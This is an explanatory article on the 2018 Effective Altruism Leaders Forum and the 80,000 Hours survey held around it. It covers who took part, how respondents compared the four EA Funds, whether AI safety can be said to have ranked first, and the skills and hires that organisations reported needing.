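# The 2018 EA Leaders Forum and its survey of cause priorities and talent needs

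## The meeting, its invitees and the people who answered the survey

The EA Leaders Forum was an invitation-only annual meeting for people from effective-altruist organisations. In a survey around the June 2018 meeting, most of those who compared four donation funds picked the long-term future fund as the best. Respondents were not asked to rank AI safety as a cause, though people often remember the result as AI safety coming first.

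Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. They use "cause" to mean a problem area that competes for money and people, such as global health, animal welfare or AI safety. AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, and includes strategy and policy as well as technical research. Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe (2018) argued in *CEA on community building, representativeness, and the EA Summit* that the movement should not favour any cause from the start, and should choose by impartially estimating impact. By then, many of the movement's most involved members had come to accept longtermism, the view that effects on the long-term future are most of what matters when choosing how to do good. Longtermists often rate AI safety highly, but they also have other concerns, such as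 engineered pandemics.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) organised the forum. It also ran the EA Global conferences, supported local groups and managed EA Funds, a platform where donors pool their money and fund managers choose the grants. The four funds were Long-Term Future, EA Community, Animal Welfare, and Global Health and Development. CEA staff wrote in *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017) that their best guess was that work on the long-term future was likely to be the best way to help others, but that there was a good chance they were wrong.

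The survey came from 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want their work to do good. Much of it concerned hiring, as the title of 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) suggests. Besides comparing the four funds, respondents said which skills their organisations lacked, how much in donations they would give up to keep a recent hire, and how they first came across effective altruism.

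### The June 2018 meeting

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) held the Leaders Forum immediately after EA Global in San Francisco, which 550 people attended from 8 to 10 June 2018. 80,000 Hours places the forum in Oakland, across the bay. *CEA update, July 2018* (2018) has only a short paragraph on it, which gives its purpose as building collaboration and connections between EA organisations. Participants discussed problems facing the whole movement, such as groupthink, and compared their practices on hiring and metrics. They also looked for ways to help one another with staff shortages and other bottlenecks. The update mentions no session on ranking causes.

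The forum fitted CEA's plans for 2018. CEA's staff used the model of a marketing funnel, with newcomers at the top and the most committed people at the bottom, and that year they concentrated on the bottom. Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe gave small retreats for highly engaged people as an example.

The Leaders Forum was a different event from the EA Summit, a conference for community builders held that August. Paradigm Academy, a separate organisation, incubated the summit, and more than 100 people came. CEA gave the summit $10,000 and three of its staff attended, but the summit had no part in the survey.

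### The series from 2016 to 2019

CEA counted the 2018 forum as the third. It invited about 100 people to the first, in 2016, and 62 came. The programme had no particular theme. The second forum, held in Oakland in August 2017, focused on the movement itself, with sessions on community health, strategy and risks to EA, and the organisers invited fewer people to suit that focus. According to 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017), community building was the main topic, so many attendees did that work professionally.

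By 2019 the forum had become a retreat for "around 40 key people", according to the Centre for Effective Altruism (*CEA's 2019 Annual Review*). A CEA employee explained that year that the organisers preferred people who try to shape the movement's overall direction, whichever cause they favour, to people who mostly do research within one cause. As an example, the employee thought that the chief executive of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that many effective altruists support, would get little out of most of the sessions. The employee first described the theme as "movement building", then corrected this to say that the organisers had meant the movement's goals, health and trajectory more than the recruitment of new members.

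A reference entry on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion board, describes the Leaders Forum as an annual event for a few dozen core members, including heads of organisations and major donors. A Virtual Coordination Forum replaced it in 2020.

80,000 Hours ran the first survey in August 2016, when it approached organisations rather than individuals. Sixteen replied, and 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of* (2017) covers their hiring needs and finances but does not mention the forum or any question about causes. The survey became linked to the meeting in 2017, when 80,000 Hours collected most of its 38 responses in Oakland, emailed groups that had not attended, and introduced the comparison of the four funds.

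### Invitees, attendees and respondents

"The leaders at the forum" can mean the people the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) invited, the people who came, or the people who filled in the survey. These groups overlap, but nobody can reconstruct the overlap for 2018, because there appears to be no public invitation list or attendance figure. CEA had planned a review of its work in 2018, which would have been a natural place to give an attendance figure. In an April 2019 note added to *CEA is fundraising for 2019*, staff wrote that a change of leadership had delayed the review and that they were not certain they would publish it that year.

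| Year | Invited to the forum | Attended | Asked to take the survey | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 100 | 62 | no public figure | 16 organisations |
| 2017 | no public figure | no public figure | no public figure | 38 people |
| 2018 | no public figure | no public figure | 55 people | 37 people |
| 2019 | 58 on the initial list | around 40 | 56 people | 33 people |

Most of what is known about the 2018 invitations comes from people who remarked that they had not been invited in 2019. Someone from LessWrong, an online forum about rationality with close ties to effective altruism, wrote that CEA had invited no representative of the site in 2019 but had invited the writer in 2018. Someone from Rethink Charity, which supports local EA groups among other projects, said that CEA had left it out in 2019 after inviting it in "previous years", but did not specify which.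 Both organisations appear among the 2018 survey's respondents, which is consistent with their having been invited, though answering the survey does not prove an invitation to the forum.

It is also unclear how CEA chose its guests in 2018, because its account of the procedure describes 2019. That year Amy Labenz, who ran the event, drew up a longlist with suggestions from some outside advisers. Labenz, Julia Wise and Max Dalton, all of CEA, then voted yes, no or maybe on each name, often with comments, and Labenz used the votes to make the final decision. CEA declined to say which organisations it had invited, explaining that some did not want to be publicly associated with the movement. CEA may have used much the same process in 2018, but Dalton became interim director only in January 2019 and the staff described the whole process as relatively ad hoc, so it is not safe to assume the details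 were the same. It was publicly known that CEA made the choice. Two months after the forum, Savoie (2018) remarked in *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* that a single organisation chose the "EAG leaders", apparently referring to this event or its circle.

The figures for the survey are firmer. 80,000 Hours asked 55 people to take part and 37 did, a response rate of 67%. Most answered in June, mostly at the forum. To fill some gaps, 80,000 Hours also emailed people who had taken part the previous year. A person could therefore answer in 2018 without having gone to Oakland, so these figures are not counts of the people CEA invited to the forum or of those who attended. In places, 80,000 Hours nevertheless calls the respondents "attendees".

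Not all 37 respondents answered every question. The average question received 25 answers, and the least answered received 18. Most respondents asked for their answers to be anonymised before anyone else saw them, and 80,000 Hours has not released individual responses, so outsiders cannot check, for instance, how the people from AI organisations voted on the funds.

### Where the 37 respondents worked

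80,000 Hours did publish the respondents' employers. It attributed 32 people to 20 named organisations and put the other five under "other".

| Respondents | Organisations |
|---|---|
| 4 | Open Philanthropy |
| 3 | 80,000 Hours |
| 2 each | Animal Charity Evaluators, Center for Applied Rationality, Centre for Effective Altruism, Foundational Research Institute, Future of Humanity Institute, Global Priorities Institute, Rethink Charity |
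| 1 each | AI Impacts, Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Charity Science: Health, DeepMind, GiveWell, LessWrong, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), OpenAI, Sentience Institute, SparkWave |
| 5 in total | Other |

According to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the largest group of respondents came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supplied roughly two-thirds of CEA's funding. CEA and 80,000 Hours, the two organisations behind the forum and the survey, had five respondents between them. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors and is the best-known organisation in the movement's work on global poverty, had one.

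Five of the 37 respondents worked at organisations whose main business is AI. DeepMind and OpenAI are companies that build advanced AI systems, MIRI and UC Berkeley's CHAI do technical research on keeping such systems safe, and AI Impacts studies how AI is likely to develop and what effects it might have. This figure is a poor measure of how many respondents cared about AI, because staff at broader organisations could also work on it. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre with two respondents, employed researchers on AI strategy, and people at a general grant-maker such as Open Philanthropy could have worked on AI or on something else.

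80,000 Hours classified the respondents by what they worked on. It put 10 under the long-term future, 8 under meta-research (presumably research on priorities and methods, as opposed to work on one cause), 7 under movement building, 4 under animal welfare, 2 under poverty and 5 under "other". These add up to 36, one short of the full sample of 37, and 80,000 Hours does not explain the difference. The long-term future was the largest single field, but meta-research and movement building together had more people, with 15. AI safety has no separate category, so the classification doesn't show how many of the 10 worked on it.

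### The rule for inclusion

80,000 Hours aimed to survey at least one person from every organisation that had full-time staff and founders who strongly identified as part of the EA community, and it thought it had mostly succeeded. It had used the same rule in 2017. The rule didn't consider respondents' rank within their organisations, although 80,000 Hours calls them leaders throughout. It also didn't fix the number of people per organisation, and 80,000 Hours conceded that the numbers were "somewhat arbitrary".

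Many charities that effective altruists give to were founded by people outside the movement, so the rule excluded them however much money they received from it. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had excluded every charity recommended by GiveWell or by Animal Charity Evaluators, GiveWell's counterpart for animal causes, such as the Against Malaria Foundation and Mercy for Animals. Research institutes and movement-building groups met the rule's conditions more easily because effective altruists had often founded them.

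80,000 Hours also included "some community leaders who currently work at other organisations" in 2018, which is presumably why DeepMind and OpenAI are on the list. Neither was on it in 2017. That year, 80,000 Hours named CHAI, the Against Malaria Foundation and Mercy for Animals as organisations that some effective altruists supported but the sample did not cover. In 2018 CHAI had a respondent, but the two charities still had none. The number of respondents from AI organisations rose from three to five, while the whole sample shrank by one. One or two people's travel plans could account for these changes, but they mean that the 2017 and 2018 results come from slightly different mixes of people.

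80,000 Hours tried to fill the gap with a second, smaller survey. It wrote to 20 people at GiveWell or at charities that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators had recommended at some point, choosing people who had primarily identified as effective altruists before they took their jobs. Thirteen replied: three from The Humane League, two each from GiveWell, ProVeg and Compassion in World Farming, and one each from IDinsight, Charity Science: Health, Fortify Health and the Good Food Institute. 80,000 Hours reported their answers separately from those of the 37.

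## What the survey found about causes and AI safety

The main survey compared causes only through the four EA Funds. 80,000 Hours took a $1,000 donation to the EA Community Fund as the benchmark and asked respondents to estimate how much each of the other three funds would have to receive to do as much good for the world. A lower estimate meant that the respondent thought donations to that fund did more good per dollar.

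80,000 Hours converted the answers into scores, with the EA Community Fund set at 100. Each fund's score was $1,000 divided by the respondent's answer, multiplied by 100. A respondent who thought Global Health and Development would need $20,000 to do as much good as $1,000 in the EA Community Fund gave it a score of 5. One who answered $600 for Long-Term Future gave that fund a score of 167, meaning they thought each dollar would do about 1.67 times as much good there as in the EA Community Fund. These were also the median scores for the two funds among the 27 people who answered.

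| Fund | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Amount equal to $1,000 for EA Community, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future | 16 | 167 | 283 | $600 |
| EA Community | 100 | 100 | 100 | $1,000 |
| Animal Welfare | 3 | 10 | 107 | $10,000 |
| Global Health and Development | 1 | 5 | 63 | $20,000 |

The median score for Long-Term Future was about 33 times the median score for Global Health and Development. The typical respondent did not necessarily believe in that ratio, because the two medians may come from different people.

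### Disagreement and votes for the best fund

Respondents disagreed widely, and their estimates were skewed. The 90th percentile for Long-Term Future is only 1.7 times the median, while the 10th percentile is about a tenth of it. Most of the fund's strongest supporters thought it only a few times better than EA Community, but some respondents thought it several times worse. Estimates for Global Health and Development were skewed in the other direction, with a 90th percentile more than 12 times the median. That percentile is still below 100, so very few respondents can have preferred the fund to EA Community. 80,000 Hours adds that none of the respondents who worked on movement building or the long-term future thought direct work on poverty or animals equally cost-effective.

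Some of the spread may come from mistakes. After the 2017 survey, 80,000 Hours noticed that many people had answered one of the trickier questions with 1/x when they meant x. It did not name the question or report the same problem in 2018. The same mistake would be easy to make on the fund question, though, and would make a strong supporter of Long-Term Future look like a strong sceptic.

80,000 Hours also counted how many people rated each fund the best of the four, splitting a vote where someone had a tie.

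| Fund | Votes in 2017 | Votes in 2018, main table | Votes in 2018, worked out from the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future | 11.75 | 18 | 18 (67%) |
| EA Community | 6.75 | 7 | 6 (22%) |
| Animal Welfare | 1.75 | 2 | 1 (4%) |
| Global Health and Development | 2.75 | 1 | 2 (7%) |
| Total | 23 | 28 | 27 |

The published figures for 2018 differ slightly. The main table is labelled as having 27 respondents but contains 28 votes, and the summary at the top of the article also gives Long-Term Future 18 out of 28. The percentages in the appendix fit 27 respondents, with one fewer vote for EA Community and the two lowest funds in the opposite order, so it is unclear which fund came third. Long-Term Future has 18 votes in both versions, about two-thirds of the total, and EA Community is second with 6 or 7.

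The appendix also reports votes for the least effective fund. Its percentages correspond to 17 of the 27 people choosing Global Health and Development, 6 choosing Animal Welfare, 4 choosing Long-Term Future and none choosing EA Community. Long-Term Future was the most popular first choice despite those four votes.

Long-Term Future had also won in 2017, by a smaller margin, with 51% of the votes. Its median score equaled EA Community's in 2017 but was higher in 2018. The other two funds stayed in the same order and at the same distance from EA Community. In 2017, 80,000 Hours separately analyzed the votes of nine people whose main work was comparing causes, and Long-Term Future received 5.75 of them. The change between the two years is small enough that the slightly different mix of respondents could explain it.

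### Funds as a measure of causes

80,000 Hours gave two reasons why respondents' views of a fund in the 2017 results might differ from their views of its cause. Respondents might have been expressing confidence in the fund managers, including Nick Beckstead, who managed the Long-Term Future and EA Community funds. The causes might also have differed in how much money they already had. 80,000 Hours thought that Beckstead had less other money to direct than the managers of the other two funds, which could make an extra donation to his funds look more valuable.

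By June 2018 there were reasons to rate the two funds lower than the causes they supported. *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018) describes an April exchange in which a questioner learned that neither fund had made a grant since January. One survey respondent proposed a similar fund run by someone "with more bandwidth than Nick Beckstead", and thought $600 given to it would be as valuable as $1,000 given to the EA Community Fund. CEA and Beckstead agreed that he would step down after making a final set of grants in July. CEA wanted successors who could not make most of their grants through other channels.

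Respondents who judged the Long-Term Future Fund strictly as a place to send money that month might have scored it lower because of all this. The high scores suggest that most were thinking of the cause instead. Consistent with this, when 80,000 Hours asked whether the comparison was a good guide to the value of people going to work in the four areas, three-quarters chose 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. It therefore seems fair to treat the result as a rough preference for work on the long-term future over work on global health or animals.

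### Whether AI safety came first

AI safety was not among the options, so the 2018 respondents cannot have ranked it first. 80,000 Hours did not describe the result that way either, and its heading for these figures refers to "giving focused on the long-term future and the EA community". Many of the 18 people who chose the Long-Term Future Fund may have had AI safety in mind, but others could have chosen it for work on pandemics or for research into which problems matter most.

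The fund's grants show how much it overlapped with AI safety. EA Funds paid out Beckstead's last round on 15 August 2018, two months after the forum. *July 2018* (2018), EA Funds' report on that round, gives the following amounts.

| Recipient | From Long-Term Future | From EA Community |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $488,994 | none |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $174,021 | none |
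| Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) | $162,537 | $56,061 |
| 80,000 Hours | $91,450 | $75,818 |
| Founders Pledge | none | $393,939 |
| Total | $917,002 | $525,818 |

MIRI, the only recipient that works mainly on AI safety, received 53% of the Long-Term Future money. Other recipients included the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and 80,000 Hours, which encouraged people to work on AI safety and other problems. CEA received money for a new project to expand academic research on global priorities, especially questions about longtermism. Some of the remaining 47% probably helped AI safety indirectly, but nobody can say how much.

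These proportions are weak evidence of what Beckstead thought the fund was for. According to EA Funds, he set the amounts roughly by the number of staff at each organisation, then gave MIRI somewhat more because donors had put more money into Long-Term Future than into EA Community. He thought university rules would stop university groups from spending the money on saving staff time, so he left them out, which excluded much academic work on AI and other risks. He also wrote that several recipients could have qualified for either fund, and asked readers to treat the two sets of grants as one recommendation. The survey's two leading funds therefore supported overlapping work, and the choice between them was partly a choice of label.

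AI received a larger share of the next round of grants, which was run by new managers. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) reports grants of $95,500 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Of this, $75,500 went to MIRI, the AI research group Ought, an AI summer school and an AI safety "unconference", and $20,000 went to an online forecasting community. By the end of 2018, an observer could reasonably have thought the fund mainly supported AI safety. The survey respondents had answered in June, before either round.

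Respondents' written comments give a little more evidence about what they had in mind. 80,000 Hours invited them to propose another fund that would be at least about as effective as the existing four, and published 13 replies, none of which proposed a fund for AI safety. The suggestions included improving politics, breakthrough science, preventing suffering in the long-term future, and reducing the risk of war between great powers, where $400 was estimated to do as much good as $1,000 given to EA Community. One respondent thought that most of Long-Term Future's expected value came from the part devoted to existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its future potential.

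AI may have been absent because respondents cared about a broad set of long-term problems, or because they thought the Long-Term Future Fund already covered it and no additional fund was needed. One respondent to the smaller survey of animal and poverty staff wished that the fund would "focus on other things like biosecurity or climate change", which suggests that this person thought it already concentrated on something else, presumably AI. This favours the second explanation.

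### The value of people for AI roles

In a separate question that did mention AI, 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add one person to the community immediately, for each of five kinds of person. It chose these kinds from the career paths it already rated most highly. Eighteen people answered.

| Person able to fill the role | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
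|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI technical safety researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI | $350,000 | $2,500,000 | $3,290,000 | $8,200,000 |
| Senior security staffer in the US government, in an AI-related job | $450,000 | $2,500,000 | $11,830,000 | $21,500,000 |
| AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute | $190,000 | $1,430,000 | $3,950,000 | $10,000,000 |
| China specialist | $70,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,130,000 | $5,900,000 |
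| Biosecurity policy researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $250,000 | $950,000 | $1,600,000 | $3,800,000 |

The three AI roles have the three highest medians. The median for technical safety research is 2.6 times that for biosecurity policy, which is the closest the survey comes to a direct comparison of AI with another cause. Respondents also often named machine-learning expertise when asked what skills the movement as a whole would need.

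But the question offered no role in global health or animal welfare, so the answers cannot show that respondents ranked AI above either of those. Respondents were also comparing particular people as well as causes. The government role is for a senior official, while the China specialist is a capable graduate who speaks Chinese well, worries about catastrophic risks and is about to start a master's degree in public policy. A respondent who thought the two causes equally important could still have valued the official more. The China specialist might also have ended up working on AI.

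The dollar amounts are hard to interpret because, as 80,000 Hours points out, the right price depends on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some respondents may have assumed that it would cut that year's grants for effective altruism and the long-term future. Others may have thought of its very last grants, perhaps for global health thirty years later. Respondents who made the second assumption and thought little of those grants would name a much higher price for the same recruit. This affects the order of the roles less than the amounts, because each respondent presumably made the same assumption for all five. With 18 respondents, and a 90th percentile at least 15 times the 10th for every role, small differences in the table, such as the one between the China specialist and the biosecurity researcher, mean little.

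### The 2019 question about dividing resources

A year later, CEA and 80,000 Hours asked forum invitees roughly what percentage of the community's resources should go to each of several areas over the next five years. "Resources" meant some fraction of Open Philanthropy's funding, possible gifts from other large donors, and the work and influence of about 1,000 of the most engaged people. The list split AI into scenarios with shorter and longer timelines, meaning the time until advanced AI arrives. Thirty-three people took the survey.

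| Area | Average share in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Long-term future, total | 54.3% |
| AI, shorter and longer timelines together | about 30% |
| AI, shorter timelines only | about 18% |
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | about 9% |
| Near-term causes, total | 23.5% |
| Wild animal welfare | about 3.5% |
| Building the community and research on priorities, total | 20.3% |

The approximate figures come from readers' comments on the results, and the three totals come from CEA's own commentary. By subtraction, other extinction risks and broader longtermist work together had about 15%, and global health and farm animals together had about 20%. AI had the largest share of any single cause, more than the whole near-term group. Because the survey split AI into two options, every option averaged below 20%.

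AI would probably have ranked ahead of the other specific causes in 2018 too if 80,000 Hours had listed it separately, since many of the same people answered in both years. This is an inference from the 2019 survey, which asked a different question. Someone can also think AI is the most important problem and still want 70% of the resources to go elsewhere. In 2019, almost everyone allocated something to each of near-term causes, the long-term future and community building, and a few respondents worried that the movement was already betting too heavily on AI.

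In its account of the 2019 results, CEA mentions a "similar question" in 2018 whose categories were too different for a useful comparison. This was most likely the question about the four funds, because 80,000 Hours reports no 2018 question about dividing resources, and the fund question is the only one it published that compares the main causes.

Answers at the 2020 Coordination Forum followed much the same pattern. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) reports an average ideal share of 28% for AI, followed by 23% for community building, rationality and research on priorities combined. Biosecurity, global poverty and broad longtermist work have 9% each, and animal welfare has 8%. 80,000 Hours estimated that AI actually received about 13% of the movement's money and labour in 2019, and global poverty about 30%. It cautioned that staff from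 longtermist organisations made up a larger share of attendees at the 2020 event than at the Leaders Forum, which may have influenced the answers.

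## What the survey found about talent needs

Most of the survey was about hiring, and many readers found this part more practical because they were deciding which jobs to aim for. 80,000 Hours called the shortages it found "talent gaps", which some readers took to mean that a capable person could easily find work at an effective-altruist organisation. Respondents said which skills they would need and how much they valued people they had already hired, but the survey didn't measure how easy it was to get a job. An organisation can be short of managers, value its current manager at millions of dollars, and still reject nearly everyone who applies.

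### Skills in demand

80,000 Hours asked respondents to choose up to six types of talent that their own organisation would need more of over the next five years, and up to six that effective altruism as a whole would need more of. The table shows how many people chose each of the main skills and some of those near the bottom of the ranking.

| Skill | Own organisation | EA as a whole |
|---|---|---|
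| Government and policy expertise | 7 | 23 |
| Operations | 20 | 21 |
| Machine learning or technical AI expertise | 11 | 19 |
| Management | 20 | 17 |
| Working out what matters most and setting priorities | 10 | 15 |
| Generalist research | 19 | 14 |
| Founding and entrepreneurship | 9 | 14 |
| One-on-one social skills | 8 | 9 |
| Movement building and public speaking | 5 | 8 |
| Web development | 6 | 0 |
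| Extreme enthusiasm for effective altruism | 5 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 2 | 0 |

Respondents' own organisations mostly needed people to run them and do general research, while the movement as a whole needed more specialists. The largest difference was in government and policy expertise, which received 23 votes for the movement and only 7 for respondents' own organisations. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether respondents wanted these experts to work in government, join policy organisations outside the movement or found new ones. Machine learning, with 19 votes for the movement, showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Only five respondents worked at organisations focused mainly on AI, so many of those 19 votes must have come from people who did not have to fill that need themselves.

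Operations, the work that keeps an organisation running, came close to the top of both columns. In a comment on *Survey of EA org leaders* (2018), 80,000 Hours' EA Forum post announcing the results, Colin Bested objected that the word could mean quite different things at different organisations. Demand had risen sharply since 2017, when 80,000 Hours counted 10 votes for operations in respondents' own organisations and 13 for the movement. Between the two surveys, 80,000 Hours had published an article calling operations management one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks. Some respondents had probably read it, so the article and the survey results are not fully independent evidence of a shortage.

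Votes for movement building as a need of the movement as a whole fell from 14 in 2017 to 8 in 2018. Many people at the 2017 forum did that work professionally, which may explain part of the fall. Government and policy expertise received 23 votes in both years.

Votes are an imperfect measure of scarcity, because an organisation that plans to grow may expect to need more of a skill even if it is easy to find. 80,000 Hours suspected that most of the low scores were due to plentiful supply, and attributed philosophy's low score to a "glut of philosophy graduates". It also noted that web developers had been in significant demand as recently as 2016.

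Respondents said their hiring decisions most often depended on general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement. Specific skills mattered less than 80,000 Hours had expected. Someone trained in one of the scarce skills could therefore still lose the job to a candidate the employer thought had better judgement.

### Constraints on organisations and on the movement

Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how much a lack of talent and a lack of funding held their organisations back. In 80,000 Hours' results, talent averaged 2.8 and funding 1.5, with medians of 3 and 2. The averages were up from 2.6 and 1.1 in 2017, so funding had become slightly more of a problem relative to talent. Many organisations reported that neither was a severe constraint. 80,000 Hours suggested that these organisations might already be the right size, or might lack something else, such as management capacity or insight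 into what to do next.

For the movement as a whole, 80,000 Hours divided involvement into five stages, from first hearing about effective altruism to having more impact as a dedicated member. Respondents ranked the three stages where they thought the movement was losing most. They ranked the step from moderate engagement to dedication first. The survey's examples of dedication were jobs at EA organisations, research in fields such as AI safety, and donations of over $1 million. Helping dedicated people achieve more came second.

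The answers were almost identical to those of 2017. 80,000 Hours separately surveyed nine people from animal and poverty organisations, who put more weight on the earlier stages, such as attracting interest and encouraging first steps. This may be because a charity that wants people to donate or stop eating meat can benefit from many moderately committed supporters.

### The value of existing staff

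80,000 Hours asked respondents to think of a typical recent hire and say how much money they would need to receive today to be "indifferent about that person having to stop working for you or anyone" for three years. Respondents answered separately for senior hires, such as a director of research, and junior ones, such as a research assistant or web developer.

| | Senior, 2017 | Senior, 2018 | Junior, 2017 | Junior, 2018 |
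|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Median | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Average | $8,200,000 | $7,400,000 | $1,300,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 90th percentile | $19,000,000 | $20,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,210,000 |

The 2018 survey received 27 answers for senior hires and 26 for junior ones. 80,000 Hours described the results as very similar to those of 2017, although the median for senior hires had tripled and the average had fallen. With so few answers, so widely spread, the median can change a lot without any general change of opinion.

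The amounts are far above normal salaries but not absurd. *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, a May 2019 follow-up from 80,000 Hours, gives GiveWell as an example. GiveWell had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities, or about $4 million per employee. Someone who improved its recommendations by a few percent could be worth millions of dollars over three years.

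Even an accurate figure would not measure the value of the next applicant, because a recent hire has already been found, selected and partly trained, and has begun to earn colleagues' trust. An organisation that hires someone new has to repeat this work, which mostly takes senior staff's time, and may find after a year that the person doesn't suit the job. The next applicant may also be only slightly better than the runner-up, in which case the organisation would lose little without them.

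Small differences between candidates can still matter a lot. In an illustration from 80,000 Hours, each hire takes up management time worth $100,000 a year. A candidate who produces $150,000 of value a year therefore adds a net $50,000, one who produces $110,000 adds $10,000, and one who produces $100,000 adds nothing. The first produces only 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much to the organisation. An organisation in this position would try hard to keep its best employee and could still be right to reject a competent applicant.

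The figures could also be high because respondents placed a low value on extra money. An organisation that can raise funds whenever it wants has little use for another million dollars, so it may ask for several million to give up an employee of ordinary value. Respondents could have imagined passing the money on to a needier group, but 80,000 Hours doubted that they all did. Answers from those who did not are a poor guide for a donor who can choose where to give.

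### How much sooner was worth

80,000 Hours also measured how urgently organisations wanted staff. It asked respondents how many years later two people as able as their last good hire would have to arrive for the two options to be equally good. The median answer was two years.

This implies an annual discount rate, the rate at which a hire loses value for each year of delay. At a rate of r, two hires in two years are worth 2/(1+r)² hires now. The median respondent considered them worth one hire now, so (1+r)² = 2 and r is about 41%. Three respondents answered six months instead of two years, which implies a rate of 300% a year.

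Some of this impatience came from a misunderstanding. A few respondents told 80,000 Hours that they had given the second person little value because their organisation didn't need two people with the same skills. They would therefore have wanted the pair to arrive very soon, which raises the discount rate. The median discount rate for donations was only 16%, so $100,000 now was worth about as much as $156,000 in three years.

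80,000 Hours had little confidence in any of these figures. It said it "would not recommend updating very much" on the staff valuations, and warned more strongly against changing plans based on the discount rates. Respondents had answered quickly, and the previous year's published results might have influenced them. 80,000 Hours added in 2019 that mistakes had probably inflated the valuations.

### The dispute over "talent gaps"

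Peter Hurford challenged the results the day after the announcement, in a comment on 80,000 Hours' post. Hurford was recruiting for Rethink Priorities, a research group within Rethink Charity, and reported that it had no difficulty finding junior staff and was turning away strong senior applicants too. Hurford said that money, management capacity and the danger of growing too fast limited the group more than a lack of good applicants did, and would not have given up hundreds of thousands of dollars in donations for a good hire. Hurford wondered whether Rethink was less picky than other organisations or attracted different people because it focused less on the long-term future.

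Two weeks later Hurford wrote that Rethink Priorities' latest hiring round had attracted high-quality applicants "beyond our wildest dreams". The group was expanding as fast as it responsibly could and still had to reject people it wanted to hire. Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes giving to fight global poverty, reported a similar experience that December. These accounts come from a few employers, and two of Rethink Charity's own staff were among the survey's respondents, but the accounts show that not every employer faced the shortage.

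Hurford also defended earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Hurford would not have been surprised if it were the best option for more than half of the people committed enough to fill in the EA Survey, and thought that effective altruists might have overcorrected against it. Hurford had the impression that they had once held it in high regard but that it had become "depressing and low-status".

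80,000 Hours replied that earning to give could be an excellent choice and that it did not want to demoralise people who chose it. It still thought that most people who might suit one of its priority career paths should try that path first and keep a back-up. On hiring, someone replied that the disagreement came from large differences between candidates, and suggested that Hurford be pickier. They also argued that scarce management time made existing staff even more valuable. Hurford agreed that candidates differed a lot, but said that many of those Rethink rejected would have been worth hiring even after all the costs.

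Another commenter, AGB, argued that the dispute depended on what happens to the runner-up. Suppose one candidate would produce $500,000 of value a year for an organisation and the next best would produce $400,000. The organisation gains $100,000 a year from having the better candidate apply. But if the runner-up then finds equally useful work elsewhere, the world gains close to the full $500,000. Effective altruists had commonly assumed roughly this outcome. AGB had come to think it more likely than not that the runner-up would spend a long time unemployed, or stay in an ordinary job and donate far less, which would reduce the gain to nearer $100,000. It seems that both sides could be right about their own organisations while readers drew the wrong conclusion about their own prospects.

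In *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (November 2018), 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame for the confusion. It advised people to name the skill a field lacks, because "talent constrained" sounds as if anyone talented could help. Posts that require more unusual skills are harder to fill because fewer people have those skills, so a severe shortage may be bad news for most applicants. It put typical acceptance rates at 1% to 10%, so an employer three times as keen to hire would still accept only 3% to 30% of applicants.

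80,000 Hours added a notice to the survey article in April 2019, warning that the page could mislead people who had not read the clarifications. By then some people had already acted on the message without those clarifications. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* describes a job-seeker who had heard about talent gaps and expected any generally capable person to get a job at an EA organisation fairly easily.

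The argument continued in July 2025, when *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* proposed dropping the usual advice to apply even without meeting the criteria. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, complained that each new job opening seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. In reply, the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board agreed that jobs at EA organisations were very competitive, but said there were many useful jobs elsewhere.

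### The effect on career advice

The 2018 answers supported a change 80,000 Hours had already made. Over the previous year, it had shifted its material from reaching new people and getting them interested towards helping committed people find important work and do it well, because it agreed with respondents about the main bottleneck.

The survey article recommended that people with the scarce skills consider working directly on important problems. It warned that most people would not be a good fit for the surveyed organisations, but it also twice invited readers to find out about jobs there, and said that such a job was likely to be the best option for anyone who was a good fit. Readers could easily come away more encouraged than warned.

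In May 2019, 80,000 Hours gave more cautious advice. It estimated that the roughly 20 organisations had only 20 to 40 openings a year in total, fewer than a large consulting firm has, and said that nobody should plan a career around them. It still encouraged people to apply if doing so would not harm their prospects elsewhere. It also still held that people who could fill a specific shortage should usually try that before earning to give.

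80,000 Hours also concluded that talent needs were stable enough to justify long-term training, because the 2017 and 2018 results were similar. But one year is too short to test this well, and votes for operations had doubled in that time. In November, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that shortages can change quickly, while someone building up skills may need to look 5 to 20 years ahead.

### Which needs lasted

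In the 2019 forum survey, operations fell to sixth among the movement's needs, the largest drop of any skill, while management and government expertise stayed near the top. CEA thought recruitment might have begun to ease the shortage of operations staff.

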